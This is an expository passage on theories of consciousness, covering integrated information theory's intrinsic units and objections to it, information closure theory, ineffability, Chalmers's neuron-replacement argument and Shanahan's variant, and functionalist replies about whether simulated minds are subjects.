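The 2018 method tested how integrated a system of black boxes was by cutting between the small elements. These cuts often went through the middle of a box, which contradicted the premise that the system consisted of boxes. *Intrinsic units* (Marshall, Findlay and colleagues, 2026) instead tests each box directly. A group counts as a unit only if its φ_s is above zero and higher than that of any valid system built from its own members. Its φ_s doesn't have to be higher than that of larger sets, because a unit is only a part of a complex.

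In one example, single elements have a φ_s of 0.024, while a pair joined by a very weak link has a φ_s of 0.005. The pair can't be a unit because its φ_s is lower than that of its elements. This stops an analyst from counting parts that barely interact as one mind.

Marshall and colleagues' black-boxing example has eight elements in two mirror-image halves. Each half has a φ_s of 0.030, higher than that of any smaller set inside it, so it can serve as a unit. When the halves are treated as two units and observed over two steps, the network has a φ_s of 1.118, compared with 0.135 for the best set of single elements. Marshall and colleagues didn't check every alternative. The four on/off elements in each half have 256 possible histories over two steps, and there are about 10⁷⁷ ways to sort those histories into the two states a unit must have.

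From the perspective of the complex, a unit has no internal structure, so a change inside it should leave experience unaltered unless it switches the unit's state. For example, if the units are small columns of neurons that update every 30 milliseconds, many changes in the exact timing of spikes would affect the brain but not the experience. This bold prediction implies that the right summary of each part of a conscious brain is a single bit.

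The winning level also depends on details of the measure, which researchers are still revising. *Intrinsic cause-effect power* (2025) recalculated φ_s for a pair of imperfect AND gates after adding a requirement that the system have a range of possible states. One coarse unit could still score higher than the two gates, but whether it did depended on how deterministic the gates were.

### Problems with the theory

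Nobody has calculated φ_s or Φ for a real physical system. Barrett and colleagues argue that these quantities are undefined for a brain. The formulas require the probability of each next state given only the present one, at every possible level of detail. But in many coarse descriptions, such as the summary of the particle in two valleys, the next state also depends on earlier ones. The calculation also assumes that all states are equally likely, which makes no sense for a quantity like voltage that varies continuously without fixed limits.

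The best-known supporting evidence comes from experiments that apply a magnetic pulse to the brain and record the electrical response. The response is more varied and spreads further in people who are awake than in people who are in deep sleep or under anaesthesia. This fits the idea that consciousness needs both variety and integration, but it also fits some rival theories. Barrett and colleagues call the measure used in these experiments a proxy for Φ rather than an approximation, because Φ is undefined and so nobody can bound the error.

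The computer scientist Scott Aaronson pointed out in 2014 that a grid of inactive logic gates would have an arbitrarily high Φ if it were large enough. Barrett and colleagues reply that the grid's experience would resemble an empty space that never changes, so a high Φ need not mean a rich mind. This reply makes the example less absurd, but it leaves unclear what Φ measures.

The theory also implies that every piece of matter belongs to exactly one complex, though nearly all complexes would have almost no experience. Barrett and colleagues don't consider this a serious problem, because every other account of consciousness also has implausible consequences.

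The exclusion rule raises a more troubling objection for anyone looking for the edge of a mind. If someone strengthens the connections between a complex and its neighbours until the larger set has a higher φ_s, the smaller set stops having an experience of its own, even if nothing inside it has changed. The philosopher Hedda Hassel Mørch argued that this contradicts the theory's claim that consciousness is intrinsic. Barrett and colleagues think the two are compatible if "intrinsic" means only that consciousness doesn't depend on an observer's point of view. Even so, nobody could find such a border by studying only the inside of a system.

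### A process that predicts itself

In *Information Closure Theory of Consciousness*, Chang, Biehl and colleagues (2019) observe that people are aware of neither the firing of single neurons nor the large-scale interactions between people, and conclude that consciousness belongs to an intermediate level of description. Single neurons are noisy, but averages over time or over many neurons are steadier and can predict their own future better.

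Their theory builds on informational closure but excludes its trivial cases, such as a process that has nothing to do with its environment. Let Y be a coarse description of part of a system, and E its environment. Chang and colleagues measure non-trivial closure:

NTIC = I(Yₜ₊₁; Eₜ) − I(Yₜ₊₁; Eₜ | Yₜ).

The second term is zero when Y is closed to E. NTIC is high if the environment contains a lot of information about Y's next state but Y's present state already contains that information. According to the theory, Y is conscious if and only if it is closed to the detailed state of the whole universe and its NTIC with its environment is positive. Its present state is what it is conscious of, and its NTIC is its level of consciousness.

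Under this definition, a clock that keeps perfect time counts as conscious if another such clock is nearby. Someone who doesn't know the time has 16.4 bits of uncertainty about the reading of a clock that counts the seconds of a day. Seeing the other clock would remove all of that uncertainty, but so would knowing the first clock's previous reading, so the first clock has an NTIC of 16.4 bits. Its minutes and seconds can also be predicted from their own previous values, without the hour, so they count as another conscious process, with an NTIC of 11.8 bits. The definition has no exclusion rule for choosing between the two.

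The theory is also too strict in another way, because exact closure fails whenever something surprises a person. An unexpected bang changes what the person experiences next, and that change could be predicted from the state of the surrounding air but not from the person's present state. Chang and colleagues recognise that closure is hard to achieve in realistic environments, which a system can observe only in part. A version of the theory that tolerated some surprise would need a threshold and a justification for it.

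### Information lost on the way to speech

Ji, Elmoznino and colleagues (2023), in *Sources of Richness and Ineffability for Phenomenally Conscious States*, apply information theory to the narrower question of why experiences seem so hard to put into words. They equate the richness of an experience with the amount of information in the conscious state, and its ineffability with the amount lost in later processing.

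They think much of the loss happens in working memory, where brain activity settles into attractors, stable patterns that nearby patterns move towards. Many different states lead to the same attractor, so someone who knows only the attractor can't tell which state came before. Language loses more, because a word can identify an attractor without describing it. Suppose a conscious state has 1,024 equally likely values, which settle evenly into eight attractors, and the speaker has two words for the attractors. The state has 10 bits of information, the memory keeps 3, and the word conveys at most 1.

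Ji and colleagues also proved that a greater difference between two people's cognition is linked to greater ineffability. They add that a brain can roughly estimate how much information it has lost, which could explain why people report that they can't put an experience into words.

This is a plausible account of why reports are poorer than experiences, though it assumes conscious states and doesn't locate their boundary. It also leaves open whether experience is richer than working memory, which philosophers dispute. But if Ji and colleagues are right, the 1 bit a listener receives is a very poor measure of how much is going on in the speaker.

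### Replacing neurons one at a time

In *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia*, the philosopher David Chalmers (1995) argues that two systems with the same functional organisation have the same kind of experience. A functional organisation consists of components, their possible states, and the rules by which each state depends on earlier states and inputs. It has to be detailed enough to determine how the system would behave, and Chalmers thinks the level of neurons is probably sufficient.

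If the principle is false, a robot with silicon chips organised exactly like a person's neurons might have no experience. We can imagine a series of cases between the person and the robot. In the first, a chip replaces one neuron and responds to every input as that neuron did. In the next, chips replace two neighbouring neurons, and so on until no neurons are left. The person's behaviour never changes, but if the robot has no experience, then experience must either vanish suddenly or fade along the series.

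If experience vanishes suddenly, replacing a single neuron could eliminate an entire field of it. Chalmers finds this hard to believe because no known fundamental law has such a jump.

If experience fades, someone halfway along the series, whom Chalmers calls Joe, has only faint experiences. At a basketball game, Joe praises the bright red and yellow uniforms but sees tepid pink and murky brown, and he complains about the noise but hears a distant rumble. Joe is rational, and nothing in his brain has malfunctioned, yet he is wrong about everything he experiences. Chalmers accepts that this is logically possible but considers it very implausible, which leaves the option that experience doesn't change.

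A second argument covers the possibility that silicon produces different experiences instead of none. In it, a person has a silicon duplicate of part of their brain, with a switch between the two. If the neurons produce an experience of red and the chips one of blue, each flip of the switch would change the colour the person experiences. But their functional organisation stays the same, so they would never notice. Chalmers thinks this is even harder to accept.

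Schwitzgebel (2010), in *Chalmers's Fading/Dancing Qualia and Self-Knowledge*, answers that introspection could easily miss a real change of this kind. This is a good objection, because the thought experiment guarantees that the person will report no difference whatever happens to their experience, so the lack of a report is weak evidence that nothing changed. Chalmers's argument, which he presents as a case for plausibility rather than a proof, therefore depends on how reliable we think people are about their own minds.

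Mogensen points out in *How to Resist the Fading Qualia Argument* that the principle could hold even if the laws of nature allowed only neurons and similar cells to have the required organisation. The principle also doesn't show that any chip is a good enough substitute for a neuron, since it assumes the chip responds exactly as the neuron would. The models of neurons described earlier don't meet that standard.

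### Why integrated information theory disagrees

Supporters of integrated information theory start from experience instead of behaviour. *What we are is more than what we do* (2021) argues that a conscious system must exist for itself, which requires its physical parts to have causal power over one another. Many different physical structures can perform the same function, so two systems can behave identically even if only one of them is conscious.

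The simplest case compares a network that has feedback with a larger network that produces the same outputs without feedback. Signals in the larger network travel only forwards, so at least one way of cutting it loses no information, and its integrated information is zero.

*Only what exists can cause* (2022) describes a system of four logic gates and a simple computer with 117 gates that simulates it perfectly. The four gates form a single complex, while the computer breaks up into many tiny complexes. These would be the same whatever system the computer simulated, so they have no connection to the four gates.

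*Consciousness* (2014), by Tononi and Christof Koch, extends the argument to a detailed simulation of a human brain. A simulated star doesn't bend the space around the computer, and in their view a simulated brain isn't conscious either. The computer itself is real, but each of its components connects to only a few others, so they suspect it would also break up into many small complexes with low Φ. The same reasoning would apply to human-level AI on conventional hardware.

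Chalmers's series of replacements doesn't directly test this claim, because most of the physical feedback could survive if each neuron is replaced by its own chip and the chips are connected as the neurons were. In *Ascribing Consciousness to Artificial Intelligence*, Shanahan (2015) therefore changed the thought experiment so that tiny devices send each neuron's inputs to an outside computer, which simulates the neuron and returns its outputs. As more neurons are moved to the computer, the simulation also takes over the connections between them. According to Tononi and Koch's theory, consciousness should then fade to almost nothing.

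Shanahan imagines that this happens to Tononi without his knowledge. Twin Tononi still insists that he is conscious and that no digital simulation could be. Then he sees a scan showing that his neurons are inactive. He can hardly deny his own consciousness, so he would have to give up his theory. The real Tononi would have to reply that the twin is wrong to think he has any experience.

Shanahan then supposes that someone tortures the twin, wipes the memory and restores the biological brain. If the theory is right, nobody suffers. Shanahan doubts that even its most committed supporter would agree to this for $10,000. But this reluctance might only show that people aren't certain of the theory.

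His point about self-knowledge is stronger. When people say they are conscious, they haven't measured their own Φ, and a high Φ plays no separate part in producing their words. The same functional causes produce the twin's words. The theory starts from Tononi's certainty that he is conscious, but it is unclear why his certainty should count as knowledge and the twin's as an error.

*On the utility of toy models for theories of consciousness* (2025) replies to replacement arguments in general. Healthy adults can check human reports of experience against their own experience, but they have no such check for the replaced system. That is a reason to treat the twin's reports with more caution, though it doesn't show they are false.

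### A subject inside a black box

Suppose a person in a sealed room answers yes-or-no questions by pressing one of two buttons, so the rest of the world receives at most 1 bit per question. A summary that predicts every answer can still leave out that the person is in pain. If engineers replaced the room with a device that runs the summary, nobody outside would notice that the person was gone.

A good summary of a part of a brain or another system might leave out detail that matters morally. If the part contains a subject, meaning someone who has experiences, damaging or deleting it could be wrong even if everything else continues as before. An analyst could include the subject's welfare in the target Y, but only after finding out that there is a subject.

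Integrated information theory makes this worry specific. Its exclusion rule implies that a black box serving as a unit of a larger complex has no experience of its own, though one outside the complex might. Shanahan notes that the theory allows a brain to contain minor complexes alongside the main one, each with its own minimal consciousness. Barrett and colleagues suggest calling the simplest cases "proto-consciousness", partly to ease concerns about giving moral standing to too many things, but the name doesn't determine how complex a subject must be before its interests count.

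### The functionalist's reply

A functionalist can accept that a system's internal workings matter. In *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness*, Kanai and Ma (2026) revise their earlier theory, which was based only on inputs and outputs. The earlier theory merged two internal states whenever they would produce the same outputs for every possible sequence of future inputs. The bottleneck produces the same kind of grouping when it must keep all predictive information.

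The earlier theory couldn't distinguish a brain from a lookup table that lists the right response to every possible history of inputs. Chalmers's principle may have a similar weakness. If an organisation only has to be detailed enough to determine behaviour, one could describe the whole brain as a single component with an enormous number of states, and a lookup table could match that description.

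Kanai and Ma now also compare how interventions on a system's internal parts, such as disturbing a feedback loop involved in perception, change its other internal parts as well as its outputs. Two systems match only if these effects match too. The states must also be real causal distinctions in the physical system, not labels chosen by an observer. If consciousness depends on this kind of organisation, any system with that organisation is conscious, whether biological, artificial or simulated. Anyone who denies that a simulation is conscious has to identify the relevant structure it lacks.

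Supporters of integrated information theory would say that the internal property that matters is the causal structure of the hardware. Kanai and Ma don't rule this out, because their conclusion is conditional and they leave it to theories of consciousness to specify which internal interventions matter. Both sides can therefore agree that two black boxes with identical interfaces may differ in moral status. They disagree about a box that contains a faithful simulation of a person on an ordinary computer. If the simulation has all the organisation that matters to a functionalist, the functionalist would say that deleting it destroys a subject, while Tononi and Koch would say that it never contained one.
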